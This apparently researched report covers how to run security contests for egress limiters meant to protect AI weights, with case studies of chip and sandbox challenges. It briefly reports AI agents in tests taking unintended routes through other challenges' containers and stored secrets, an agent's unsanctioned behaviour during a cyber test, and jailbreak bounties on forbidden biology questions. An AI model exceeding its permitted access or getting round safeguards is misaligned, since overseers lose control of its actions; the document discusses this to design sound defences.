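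Nova's organisers worried about attackers who repeat one successful trick, so they multiply the attacker's success rate by a measure of diversity. The measure compares the wording of successful conversations, so an attacker can do well by rephrasing the same idea. Sahai and colleagues accept this drawback and chose the measure partly because it was simple. A limiter contest can use a better measure, in which judges count all attacks that one repair stops as a single flaw. The judges must understand the device well enough to recognise when one repair would stop several attacks.

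#### Collusion

Parker and colleagues argue that their scoring discourages builders and breakers from helping each other, because whatever one gains the other loses. But they also award separate prizes for building and breaking, so a builder with no hope of a prize loses nothing by telling a friend about the flaws in its design. A group could even enter a deliberately weak design so that its own breakers can score points.

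Sharing points among finders doesn't fully prevent breakers from colluding either. Suppose Team A and a rival have both found a flaw, so each gets half the points. If Team A tells a friendly Team B about the flaw, all three teams get a third, and A and B together have two thirds. A group that registers as two teams has the same advantage.

In WhibOx, a builder and a breaker can both win, because the builder keeps the peak score. A builder could wait until the last day and then give the key to an accomplice, who would collect the full value. Before the 2024 edition ended, contestants asked about using several accounts, and the organisers said that nobody may break a design from a team they belong to. This rule is hard to enforce when contestants can stay anonymous and nobody verifies their email addresses.

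The rule lets builders attack everyone else's designs, which seems sensible because builders did well as breakers in the Maryland contests. In the 2024 WhibOx contest, the two best builders were also the two best breakers, and each one's breaking score equaled the score of the other's best design.

Organisers need rules for themselves as well. In 2017, two members of the WhibOx organising committee were on the team that broke the winning design. They published their method, and a university ran the server, but the contest's *Competition Rules* for that year required builders to reveal their key temporarily to the server for checking. By 2021, builders only had to prove mathematically that they knew the key. In a limiter contest, the organisers hold the random file that breakers are trying to extract, so nobody with access to it should have any connection to a breaking team.

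For the teams, the best protection is to verify everyone's identity, allow each person to join only one team, and limit how many points a team can earn from any one design. The organisers could also hand out devices in plain cases with code numbers, much as Nova shuffles its teams' identities before each tournament. Verifying identities rules out anonymous entrants, some of whom may be very good, and none of these measures can stop friends on different teams from talking.

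### A score sheet for a limiter contest

Builders should first submit their devices and take the service test. Breakers then get copies to study for some weeks. After that, every team has an official run against every device. Builders see the confirmed reports, make repairs and retake the service test before breakers get a second round.

| Item | Builder | Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Service test and readable design documents | Required for a place in the ranking | None |
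| Break: more than the cap plus 5% gets out (25.9 GB plus 5% in the earlier example) | −50 for each distinct flaw, and −50 more if the attack still works in round two | 100 for each flaw, shared equally among the teams that found it |
| Smaller leak: at least one intact block gets out with the permitted port unplugged | −20 for each distinct flaw | 20, shared |
| Flaw that nobody demonstrates but judges confirm from a written report | −10 | 10, shared |
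| Flaw reported only in round two that also works on the round-one device | Normal deduction | Half the normal points |
| Most that one team can earn from one device | None | 200 |
| Delay, power use and price | Tie-breaker only | None |

In the table, all builders start at zero and cannot earn points to offset a flaw. This is the main difference from Build It, Break It, Fix It, where speed could make up for a security breach. The second deduction for an unrepaired break comes from the GitHub contest, since offering points back didn't persuade enough builders to fix their programs. Some hardware flaws will be impossible to repair in a few weeks, and builders will lose the full 100 points for them. This is reasonable because a customer would have to replace the device.

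Suppose three builders enter. Two breaking teams find the same header flaw in the first device, so each earns 50 points. The builder repairs it in time and finishes on −50. A third breaking team finds a very slow leak in the second device, earning 20 points and leaving that builder on −20. The third device blocks all traffic, so it fails the service test and is not ranked. The second builder wins, but the third would have won a contest that counted only leaks.

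The point values are a judgement, and the organisers should expect to change them. In a pilot contest, the Maryland team gave security flaws twice as many points as ordinary errors. It then raised the ratio to four to one and was happier with the results. Before publishing the rules, the organisers of a limiter contest could hold a small trial in which a few colleagues try to win with a useless device or a worthless attack.

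## Setting prizes, recruiting breakers and publishing flaws

Skilled breakers can usually earn money elsewhere, so the prize largely decides how many hours they spend on a device. Suppose a contest offers $50,000 for the first break, and a breaker puts the chance of winning it at 5%. The prize is then worth $2,500 on average. If the breaker could otherwise earn $100 an hour, that pays for 25 hours, or about three working days. In general, a prize V with a chance p of winning pays for

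H = p × V / w

hours of work, where w is what the breaker could earn per hour elsewhere.

By this formula, a prize pays for less testing when the safeguard looks stronger. If the breaker puts the chance of breaking the device at 1%, the same $50,000 pays for only five hours. Extra entrants also reduce each team's expected winnings. If 20 teams each have an independent 5% chance of finding a break, there is about a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, but each team has only about a 3.2% chance of being first. The prize then pays for 16 hours of each team's work.

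The chance of success also depends on the hours spent. A team that needs 200 hours to learn how a limiter works before it has any chance of success won't start for a prize that pays for 25 hours. Some people enter out of curiosity, for the reputation or for course credit, so contests often get more work than the formula predicts. Relying on these motives to attract specialists who have to pay for laboratory time would be risky.

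### Four ways to pay breakers

Six weeks of full-time work by a team of four comes to 960 hours, or $96,000 at the same rate. Eight such teams would cost $768,000 in guaranteed fees. If each team has a 5% chance of finding a break, the sponsor would have to offer a single prize of about $2.3 million to draw the same effort. The sponsor would pay it only about a third of the time, so the average cost would again be $768,000. A prize is cheaper than fees only if breakers overestimate their chances or have other reasons to enter.

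| Payment | Example | Effort it tends to draw | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prize for the first break | $50,000 | Quick attempts by people who already know similar devices | Effort falls as the device looks stronger, and nobody earns anything for a second flaw |
| Payment per flaw | $1,000 to $50,000, by severity | A wide search that starts with the easy flaws | Long attempts that may fail earn nothing |
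| Guaranteed fee | $96,000 per team | Full-time work on hard targets | The team earns the same if it doesn't try very hard |
| Payment for documented failures | $3,000 per accepted account | More hours on hard targets, and a record of what didn't work | Breakers may pad their reports |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered a single prize of $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that would make the model answer all five of a set of forbidden biology questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward. The company may also pay smaller sums for partial success, at its discretion. Breakers can't know in advance what a discretionary award will be worth, so a limiter contest would do better to publish a price for each smaller leak.

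Paying breakers for documented failed attempts solves part of the problem with strong devices, because the payment doesn't shrink as the chance of a break falls. Paying $3,000 for an accepted account of a failed attempt would fund 30 hours of work, on top of the 25 that the prize pays for.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, combines a guaranteed fee with this kind of record. ARIA planned to fund three to six blue teams, at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, to build software with mathematically proven security properties. A single red team would get £2 million to £3 million to attack all the teams' software. Work runs in eight-week cycles: six weeks of building, one of attack and one of review. The red team can watch the builders' work throughout, and must report the attacks it tried and their results, including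 failed attacks.

If the programme completes seven cycles with four blue teams, a fee of £2.5 million comes to about £90,000 per system attacked. This is a useful benchmark for a limiter contest, particularly since ARIA lists protecting model weights among the goals it would fund. But a single red team has one set of habits and blind spots, and ARIA gives it only a week for each formal attack.

For limiters, a sponsor with $1 million might spend $600,000 on fees for six chosen teams, set aside $300,000 for prizes for breaks, and spend the remaining $100,000 on written accounts. The fees would ensure that somebody works full-time on the strongest device, and the prizes would give those teams a reason to keep going. This split is a judgement, and a sponsor with little money should probably reduce the number of teams before reducing the fee per team.

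### What comparable flaws sell for

A breaker who finds a valuable flaw can sell it to someone other than the organisers. Current prices from the brokers who resell flaws to governments are hard to find, but the prizes at Pwn2Own offer a public comparison. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws and reports them to the companies affected, runs this contest on widely used products. According to *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026), it paid $1,298,250 for 47 previously unknown flaws in May 2026, an average of about $27,600 each. Security Point Break (2026) lists far larger prizes for the best flaws, such as $200,000 for taking over Microsoft's Exchange mail server and $175,000 for escaping the sandbox (the isolated area for untrusted code) of its Edge browser.

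The commercial product most similar to an egress limiter is probably a firewall, which also sits between a network and the outside world. In 2025, the security company Sophos offered up to $50,000 for a flaw in its firewall.

These prices matter less for a prototype. Hardly anybody would buy a flaw in a limiter that exists only as six test units, so the prize mainly has to cover the breakers' time. But if the limiter uses a network processor that thousands of companies have installed, breakers could sell a flaw in that processor. The organisers would then have to pay close to the market price, or accept that a breaker may keep the best finding and hand in a lesser one.

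### Vercel's sandbox challenge

In August 2026, the cloud company Vercel ran a contest whose target was more like an egress limiter than most contest targets are. The target was Vercel's sandbox, where AI agents can run untrusted code. Each sandbox is a small virtual machine, and a firewall outside it checks every outgoing connection. Vercel (2026) explains that hostile code doesn't have to escape from the machine if it can find one network path that the designers overlooked. Vercel assumes that the attacker controls everything inside the virtual machine, which is also the right starting point for testing a limiter.

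Breakers could win by escaping the virtual machine, reaching or crashing another customer's sandbox, or defeating the firewall, for example by sending data to a forbidden destination. The contest didn't test a limiter, which caps how much data may leave, because the firewall restricts only where data may go. Vercel excluded attacks that broke only an inner layer, which it doesn't treat as a security boundary.

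The contest ran from 18 August to 1 September through the bounty platform HackerOne, with a pool of $1 million:

| Severity | Payment per report |
|---|---|
| Low | $1,000 to $5,000 |
| Medium | $5,000 to $10,000 |
| High | $10,000 to $25,000 |
| Critical | $25,000 to $50,000 |

The top payment was for reading or altering another customer's data. Each report had to describe a single underlying flaw and demonstrate it live, since Vercel refused to pay for flaws found only by analysing code. Someone who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere would give up about $8,000 by working full-time for the two weeks, so they would need a 16% chance of the top payment to break even. The pool could fund 20 top payments, and the contest would end early if the money ran out, which gave breakers a reason to report flaws quickly instead of saving them up.

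Vercel planned to assess reports until a month after the competition closed, then publish the techniques and its fixes. A search in early December 2026 found no such publication. Without it, people outside Vercel can't tell whether anyone breached the sandbox or how hard participants tried.

In an earlier contest, held after a serious flaw in widely used web software became public in late 2025, Vercel invited breakers to get attacks past its web firewall. According to Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025), the company worked with 116 researchers, paid them over $1 million and made 20 updates to the firewall in 48 hours. Payment per flaw suits a target like this, where many tricks may work and the owner can block each one within hours, whereas the builder of a hardware limiter might need months for a single repair.

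### OpenAI's larger bounties and ARIA's arena

OpenAI raised its ordinary security bounties in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses. An exceptional one earns up to $100,000, or $172,000 with every bonus, close to what Pwn2Own paid for the Edge escape. OpenAI had already raised the ceiling from $20,000 to $100,000 in an earlier increase, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*.

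OpenAI pays more for a report with a reliable demonstration, because this helps its engineers isolate and fix the flaw. Returning researchers move up through five loyalty tiers, and temporary campaigns offer separate bonuses for newly launched features. OpenAI also applied the new rates to reports awaiting payment and topped up awards from the previous 30 days. An organiser who raises prizes during a contest should do the same, or breakers will learn to hold reports back in the hope of a rise.

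Bounties still let outsiders decide what to attack. OpenAI announced the same month that it had also arranged for the security firm Cathedral to use its models to test its defences alongside its own staff. A limiter's sponsor could divide the work similarly, hiring teams for the parts that outsiders find unrewarding.

ARIA is preparing a standing contest, the Scaling Trust Arena, in which AI agents will trade, make payments and operate machines in a small economy housed in a physical space in the UK. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, teams will compete to run successful organisations, red teams will earn rewards for demonstrating weaknesses in them, and the Arena will open in early 2027. ARIA's original plan, in its *Request for Proposal* (2026), was to open in October 2026, with a tentative £250,000 in prizes each quarter and a grand prize of £1 million each season.

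In a standing contest, a team of breakers that spends 200 hours learning the system can reuse that knowledge every quarter, so the preparation may be worthwhile even if no single round would justify it. Quarterly rounds on improved versions of the same limiter could have this effect, although builders and breakers would both tend to specialise in that one design. ARIA's arena itself is about how AI agents deal with one another, and its published plans do not cover a limiter.

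### AI agents as entrants

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models succeeded without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute hadn't planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

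The models had some help. The institute had switched off their safeguards against cyberattacks, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A company network also has far more ways in than a small device with one function.

Results on real products are less one-sided. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on attack tasks against current off-the-shelf software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. The model succeeded at 63% of the easy tasks, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and at 30% of the medium ones, compared with 15%. Organisers should expect AI agents to find the simpler mistakes in a limiter's software and management ports but to be less reliable on the harder ones, and they will still need people with tools to open sealed cases.

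In the 2026 AI-based Hardware Attacks Challenge, red teams used language models to hide malicious changes in circuits. A limiter contest could borrow this format for a side event. AI agents would play a dishonest supplier and alter copies of each builder's design, and the builders would have to spot the changes.

#### Contests limited to human breakers

If an attempt by an AI agent costs $50, it is worth making for a $50,000 prize when the chance of success is above 0.1%. A human who needs 25 hours for an attempt, and values their time at $100 an hour, would want at least a 5% chance. Attacks on a limiter might cost many times $50, but agents would still make attempts that no human would find worthwhile.

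A rule that only humans may attack would therefore exclude much of what a real thief could do. It would also be nearly impossible to enforce on breakers who study the source code at home, so it would mostly handicap the honest ones. The rule could make sense for teaching or for a separate event on physical skills. But a sponsor who wants to know whether a limiter would stop a capable attacker should allow AI agents.

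Breakers may need special access to models, because the public versions of leading ones have safeguards that hinder attacks. An intruder with a stolen or openly published model wouldn't face those safeguards. Before the August contest, Vercel's chief technology officer tried an open model without safeguards against the company's sandbox. The model didn't escape, but it mapped the core of the virtual machine's operating system, built a copy to test on and wrote a tool to search for crashes. The organisers of a limiter contest could ask developers to give vetted teams models with the cyber safeguards off, like those the AI Security Institute had.

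Organisers could also run several agents against every device before the human breakers begin, and pay only for flaws the agents miss. Mozilla has moved its bounties in this direction. It wants to reward original research over findings that its own processes or freely available tools would have produced, according to Attack & Defense's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026). For a limiter, the agents' findings would also give the builders a list of easy repairs.

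#### Floods of reports and agents that leave the contest

AI also makes it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. According to Sophos, the maintainer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, ended all cash rewards in January 2026 out of frustration with such reports. A limiter contest can check claimed breaks automatically by testing whether enough of the random file reaches the receiver. It can't check written reports or accounts of failed attacks this way, so the organisers should restrict payments for these to teams they have admitted, cap the number per team and ask for complete logs.

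An agent may also win without attacking the device. According to PentesterLab (2026), the security firm ProjectDiscovery has repeatedly seen agents in its own tests take unintended routes, such as through the containers that held other challenges, or through tracing systems and stored secrets. If an agent copied the random file directly from the organisers' computer to the receiver, the count of matching blocks would look like a perfect break. This is another reason to keep that computer disconnected, and judges should read the record of what the agent did before they award anything.

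The rig itself needs strong containment for the same reason. The AI Security Institute has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during a routine cyber test. If an entrant's agent escapes the rig, the rules should require the entrant to stop it and tell the organisers immediately. The organisers also need a way to cut the power themselves.

### Conflicts of interest

Vercel paid for its August contest, and its staff decided which reports counted and how serious they were. A sponsor in this position saves at least $15,000 and gets better publicity by rating a flaw as medium instead of critical. There is no sign that Vercel did this, and its staff understand the product better than any outside judge. But customers have little reason to trust a seller's judgment of which attacks on its limiter were valid.

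One remedy is to separate funding from judging. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped fund Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, a contest on AI agents with a prize pool of $171,800. Experts from the British and American government AI institutes judged it, and breakers attacked the models without knowing whose they were. A limiter's maker could likewise pay the full prize pool to an independent organiser in advance, with any leftover money going to a later round, so that the maker would gain nothing by rejecting a break.

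Breakers can have conflicts of interest too. A firm that hopes for more work from a vendor may hesitate to embarrass it, and loyalty bonuses might make a researcher slow to dispute a decision. In ARIA's programme, the funder pays the red team, and no organisation may serve on both sides. If an AI developer sponsors the contest and breakers use its model, the company may be able to see their prompts and therefore the attacks they are preparing. Organisers should offer another model or get a written promise that nobody on the builder's side will read the prompts.

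When a control on AI chips is tested, the chipmaker would like to report that it held, a chip owner who resents the control might want it to fail, and a government might want to learn of a flaw and keep it secret. A panel with a member from each side would be slower than a single judge, but rival parties could not easily dismiss its decisions.

### Legal protection and export rules

An entrant who breaks into a device may violate laws on computer misuse or on bypassing software locks, even with good intentions. The sponsor can give permission only for what it owns. A limiter may contain another company's processor and run in a third company's data centre, so the organisers need written consent from each company. The rules should promise that nobody will sue entrants for attacks within the competition's scope or for honest mistakes about where that scope ends, and should confirm entrants'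 right to publish.

ARIA has considered a "safe harbour" or shared liability to protect the company that operates its arena, though it warns that this may not be possible in every case. Its request does not mention similar protection for the red teams, who would carry out the attacks.

Export rules are a separate problem for hardware contests. Many countries control shipments of advanced chips. American law can also treat giving controlled technical information to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A contest that gives confidential design documents to foreign breakers may therefore need licences even if no device crosses a border. Information that is already public generally falls outside these rules, which is a practical reason to publish the designs. Organisers can avoid some of the hardware controls by replacing the AI chip with a heater,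 which may also save money. Before inviting teams, they should get legal advice on each country's rules, which change often.

### Flaws that nobody can patch

Most disclosure rules assume that a fix is coming. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-stage plan for flaws found by AI, which lets the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. Software researchers often give the maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A flaw in a chip's circuitry may last as long as the chip, so a rule that delays publication until there is a patch could keep the flaw secret for years.

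Secrecy protects owners only until someone else finds the flaw. If the chance of that is 5% a month, the chance that someone finds it within a year is 46%. AI agents probably raise the monthly figure, especially for a flaw that an agent originally found. But publishing a full description helps weaker attackers, who might never have found the flaw themselves, and owners can't respond by installing an update.

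Owners can often do something else, such as posting guards, adding a second limiter or lowering the cap. A workable rule would have three dates, all fixed before the contest:

- Within days, the organisers tell the builder and every known owner.
- After 90 days, they publish the kind of attack, the access it needs, its rough cost and the devices affected, so that buyers can protect themselves.
- After a year, breakers may publish the full method, unless an independent panel finds that owners need longer.

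The right delay before publishing a flaw also depends on who relies on the device. A company that guards its own servers loses little by temporarily withholding an attack that requires opening the case. Under a treaty, one side may already be using the flaw to cheat, and secrecy then mainly hurts the side that trusts the device. All treaty partners should learn of the flaw on the same day, and no sponsor should have the right to keep it secret for its own use.

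### Open or restricted entry

Open entry brings in people the organisers have never heard of, who may try things that the usual firms wouldn't. It also makes it easier to believe that a safeguard withstood the attacks, because anyone who doubts it can try to break it. ARIA wants anyone in the world to be able to enter its arena, because it thinks only "Security by Scrutiny" will make the tools robust and widely used. According to The Stack, Vercel's boss, Guillermo Rauch, similarly wanted the sandbox contest to bring transparency about what leading AI models can and can't exploit.

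Restricted entry makes more sense when the findings are dangerous or the equipment is scarce. OpenAI took applications for its biology contest and then made the programme private, since a working attack could help someone misuse the model. A limiter contest with six rigs and 72-hour runs can't serve hundreds of teams. Organisers also need to know who the entrants are to stop collusion, comply with export law or send confidential designs.

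Nearly anyone can be allowed to attack a prototype that guards a file of random numbers, because a break exposes nothing of value. The case for vetting attackers is much stronger once a company uses the same device to protect real weights. An organiser could hold an open round on a published design, with the software running in simulation so that anyone can take part, and then invite the best teams to attack the hardware for a guaranteed fee. DARPA's 2020 bounty on secure processors had a similar qualifying contest. The second round should also admit a few specialists in physical attacks, who would have had little chance to show their skill in a simulation.

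## What hardware competitions have found

Organisers and entrants have described four chip security contests in enough detail to compare them. In one, several teams of builders defended chip layouts against a single team of breakers. DARPA and Raspberry Pi each invited outsiders to attack chips that their makers considered secure. HACK@DAC asks contestants to find flaws that the organisers have planted.

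### Malicious circuits in chip layouts

Most chip companies pay another company to make their chips. A dishonest engineer at the factory could add a small circuit, known as a hardware Trojan, that leaks a key or disables the chip. In a limiter, a Trojan might let data past the cap. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which builders tried to prevent this by leaving no room on the chip for a Trojan.

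The targets were layouts of six encryption circuits, drawn to the rules of a modern 7-nanometre process but never manufactured. Builders could shrink and rearrange a layout as long as the circuit did the same job, met its timing requirements and broke no manufacturing rule. The breakers had the complete layout files, and the organisers told them which components held sensitive data. They designed 36 Trojans, some to leak secrets and others to corrupt results or waste power. Each enlarged its target by less than 0.5%.

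Fourteen teams of builders registered, but only four produced acceptable layouts of all six circuits by the qualifying deadline in February 2023. The others mostly blamed a lack of people or time. The four teams had 23 designers, who worked an estimated 3,240 hours between them. The organisers separately recruited three experts as breakers, who worked about 1,080 hours between them.

The organisers tried to rule out worthless defences, such as the metal plate that won the 2022 layout contest. They banned filler components, which a factory can remove without harming the chip, and ran a dozen extra checks for similar tricks. About half of the builders' submissions failed, most often because of those checks.

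#### How attack and defence developed

Builders could upload a new layout at any time. An automated system then tried to add the Trojans in three ways. The least aggressive left the builders' components alone. The second removed components that the circuit didn't need before adding the Trojans. The most aggressive repeated this removal step, then moved the remaining components. Builders received their scores and error reports and, later in the contest, the altered layouts.

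The builders responded by packing their layouts more tightly. They shrank the outline, filled gaps with working components and moved the rest so that no large gap remained. In one of the hardest circuits to defend, the share of available sites filled by components rose from 53% to as much as 88%. By the end, the two gentler attacks often failed outright.

The aggressive attack fitted every Trojan into every final layout, but nearly always with errors that the breakers would have to correct before a factory could make the chip. The winning team had removed every gap in that difficult circuit that the organisers considered exploitable, but the breakers still added a data-leaking Trojan without violating any manufacturing rules.

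The organisers had frozen the breakers' methods during the contest, so that builders wouldn't face a moving target. After the final ranking in March 2023, the breakers spent until November improving them. They then tried all 36 Trojans again on the layouts of the top three teams, which makes 108 attempts:

| | Methods used in the contest | Improved methods |
|---|---|---|
| Trojans added with no errors | 1 of 108 | 18 of 108 |
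| Share with no errors after repairs by hand | About 45% | About 84% |

The second row is partly an estimate, because the breakers used a rule of thumb for which errors they could repair.

The improved methods worked best against the winner's layouts. Nine of the 36 Trojans now fitted them without errors, compared with five for the second-placed team and four for the third. The average number of manufacturing errors per attempt fell from 21 to 8 on the winner's layouts and from 52 to 35 on the third-placed team's. The breakers' rule of thumb was that more than about 30 errors were too many to repair completely. The third-placed team had added working circuits that need a secret key and had routed some wires through the chip's emptier upper layers. Its approach may have been the most durable of the three, even though it scored worse in the competition.

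The defences did little harm to power use or speed. Most teams kept or improved the quality of the original layouts, which the organisers had deliberately left loose. The main drawback was labour, since every team had to correct its last manufacturing errors by hand. An attack, by contrast, ran in tens of minutes, plus any time for repairs. The organisers published the layouts, Trojans and software, so later builders can test new defences against the improved attacks.

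### DARPA's bounty on secure processors

DARPA's contest paid cash for successful attacks on experimental processors designed to stay secure even when running flawed software. More than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on the processors between July and October 2020, according to DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021). That is an average of about 22 hours each. Breakers had only virtual access, so they couldn't open a chip or disturb its power supply.

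Four groups supplied designs:

- Lockheed Martin added a second processor that watches programs for unusual behaviour.
- MIT's Sanctum runs programs in "enclaves", protected areas of memory that even the operating system can't read.
- CHERI, from SRI International and the University of Cambridge, makes the hardware enforce limits on the memory that each part of a program can reach.
- Morpheus, from the University of Michigan, relies on encryption that changes rapidly.

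The breakers found ten valid flaws, or one for every 1,300 hours of work. MeriTalk reported that seven were critical and three were high severity. DARPA gave the breakers programs with known weaknesses to exploit and also challenged them to write their own vulnerable programs. The second task was more productive. The programme's manager told ExecutiveGov (2021) that most reports did not come from the supplied programs. PortSwigger reported that most of the critical flaws arose from interactions between layers of the system.

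#### One entrant's search

An entrant who broke both Sanctum and CHERI described the search in the account Synack published. They began by reading Sanctum's public code and wondered whether its protections would still work with two enclaves at once. The protections did not, and an attacker could use one enclave to read the contents of another. The entrant found three more flaws in Sanctum over the following months.

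CHERI was also open-source, with far more code to read. The entrant studied the processor's definition and the compiler without much success, then turned to the standard functions that allocate memory. One of these could leave old access permissions in memory that a program reused. In the final week, the entrant found that the operating system lacked a check, which allowed a second way past CHERI's protections.

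All six flaws were in the firmware, a software library or the operating system, and none was in the processor's circuits. If DARPA counted the six separately, one person out of more than 580 found six of the ten flaws. That person had written similar low-level software years earlier to take control of Blu-ray players, which gave them a head start. A contest's result can therefore depend heavily on whether two or three people with the right background enter.

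#### The unbroken Morpheus

Nobody broke Morpheus, but researchers in the competition could choose among four designs. RISC-V International, which promotes an open standard for processors, carried the news that over 500 researchers, offered tens of thousands of dollars, had failed to break the "unhackable" chip. If they had split their hours evenly among the designs, Morpheus would have received about 3,250. The successful entrant's account suggests that the split was uneven, since it describes months of work on the two designs whose code the entrant could read and no attempt on the others.

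The builders deployed three fixes while the contest was still running, and breakers verified that the fixes worked. MIT and the CHERI team sent some of their patches to the entrant to check. DARPA released its testing platform as open source in 2021.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Darpa Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks*, DARPA considered the contest a success because it had shown the chips' value and where they needed strengthening, not because the chips had resisted every attack. That is a fair claim about attacks through software, but the contest provided no evidence about attackers with physical access to the chip.

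### Raspberry Pi's RP2350 challenge

The RP2350 is a microcontroller (a small processor for controlling devices) that costs about a dollar. Its owner can lock it to run only approved software and can store secrets in memory that can't be rewritten. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge at DEF CON 2024* required breakers to make a locked chip run unapproved software and then read a 128-bit secret from that memory.

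Breakers could buy as many chips as they liked and set them up like the target. Anyone could enter except the company's staff, contractors and their families, and people barred by sanctions or export controls. Three judges decided whether an attack counted. One of them was independent and had the deciding vote.

The challenge opened on 8 August 2024 with a prize of $10,000 and a deadline of 7 September. Nobody claimed the prize by then, so Raspberry Pi doubled it and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It then received four valid entries. The rules promised a single prize, but the company paid each of the four winners the full $20,000, according to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*. Hextree, a security firm that Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip, found a fifth attack outside the contest.

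| Who found it | Kind of attack | What it achieved | Fixed in the revised chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Interrupting the memory's power supply during start-up | Restored debugging access that the owner had disabled | Yes |
| Marius Muench | A brief drop in the chip's supply voltage | Ran unapproved software | Yes |
| Kévin Courdesses | A laser pulse to the back of the opened chip | Got unapproved software past the signature check | Yes |
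| IOActive | Imaging the memory with an ion beam | Read the stored bits in pairs, but not yet one by one | No |
| Hextree | Electromagnetic pulses from a coil above the chip | Read protected memory | Yes |

All five attacks required physical access. The chip had detectors meant to halt it if someone disturbed its power supply, but breakers found several ways round them. Laser and electromagnetic pulses affect only a small part of the chip, so they can miss the places where the detectors measure. Muench exploited a timing mismatch. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the detectors suited the chip's normal clock speed, but the start-up code he attacked ran more slowly.

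Raspberry Pi admitted that it had overestimated how well the detectors worked, how much a laser attack would cost, and how hard it would be to disturb a chip twice at exactly the right moments. Courdesses built his own laser equipment on a limited budget, and his blog post *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget* (courk, 2025) includes the files for building a copy.

A strict scope might have excluded two of the four winning entries, which involved opening the chip. During the first month, a Hackaday commenter who appeared to speak for the company said they thought the rules barred this, because the aim was to find attacks that others could easily repeat.

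#### The revised chip

About half a year after announcing the results, the company released a revised chip, the A4. It fixes four of the five flaws, and Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* explains that engineers did this by changing only some of the chip's wiring layers. The company did not fix the weakness IOActive found, which lies in the memory itself, but promised advice on storing secrets so that the attack reveals less. It withdrew its remaining stock of the old chip, but by then it had sold more than half a million circuit boards with an RP2350.

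The A4 lasted about 14 months before somebody published a break. In September 2026, Ledger Donjon, the security team of a company that makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, set up an A4 as the original challenge required, with its detectors at maximum sensitivity. The team's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) reports using a laser to switch debugging access back on and recover a secret. The attack destroys the chip's packaging and requires about $250,000 of laboratory equipment. That is a quarter of the budget RAND assigns to a single OC3 operation, so a well-funded criminal group could afford it.

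#### A second challenge without a winner

Raspberry Pi launched another challenge alongside the A4, with the same $20,000 prize. Breakers had to recover an encryption key by measuring the chip's power use or other emissions while it decrypted software. The company had designed the decryption program to resist this by splitting sensitive values into random parts and shuffling the order of operations.

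After almost six months without a winner, the organisers made the target easier. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, they switched off the shuffling, removed random timing variations and invited breakers to report partial leaks. They also disclosed that in their own tests they could distinguish a key of all zeros from a key of all ones, but could not get much further. They had already extended the deadline more than once, and now moved it to 31 October 2026. A search in early December found no announced result.

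Weakening the target is a good way to learn more from a contest that no breaker is winning. If breakers succeed with the shuffling turned off, the builder knows that the full design depends on the shuffling. If they still fail, the builder has some reason to trust the splitting alone. The organisers of a limiter contest could likewise remove one defence at a time after the main event, for instance by giving breakers the password to the management port.

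### HACK@DAC and planted flaws

HACK@DAC's organisers plant flaws, so they already know much of what contestants could find. Kanuparthi and Khattri, two Intel engineers who helped start the contest, describe the method in *Raising Awareness of Hardware Security Weaknesses* (2025).

The organisers choose a working open-source chip design, write a threat model and add security features like those in commercial chips. They then use a public catalogue of hardware weaknesses to insert flaws that resemble those in real products. Some flaws appear several times in different forms, which shows whether a team's tools can find every instance or only the first.

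Contestants get the altered design and two months to work on it remotely. They report each flaw with its severity, its consequences and a proposed repair. The best teams then go to a 48-hour final at DAC, the design automation conference that hosts the event, where they receive an updated design and can use commercial testing software. Contestants compete for a place in the ranking and a chance to present their work. Several hundred people have taken part since 2018, according to DAC.

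In the early years, teams mostly searched the parts they already understood. Specialists in measuring emissions looked for leaks through emissions, and many teams concentrated on the encryption modules and processor cores. Teams whose members could cover the whole chip generally did better. Teams have since moved from reading code by hand to formal verification and automated testing, and in 2024 and 2025 most teams used AI tools for every flaw they submitted. By 2025, most of the research teams had trained their own language models for this work.

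Kanuparthi and Khattri give no detection rates, although the organisers have the list of planted flaws and the teams' reports. Those rates would be the contest's most useful data for learning what breakers miss. The closest published figure comes from the Maryland software contests, where breakers exploited about 77% of the known flaws.

#### Estimating what breakers miss

Suppose the organisers plant k flaws in a limiter and the breakers find j of them. The detection rate is

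d = j / k

If the breakers also find n flaws that the builder made by accident, and those were equally hard to find, the builder's total is roughly

N = n / d

If the breakers find six of ten planted flaws, d is 60%. If they also find three of the builder's own flaws, N is 3 / 0.6, or five, so about two are still hidden.

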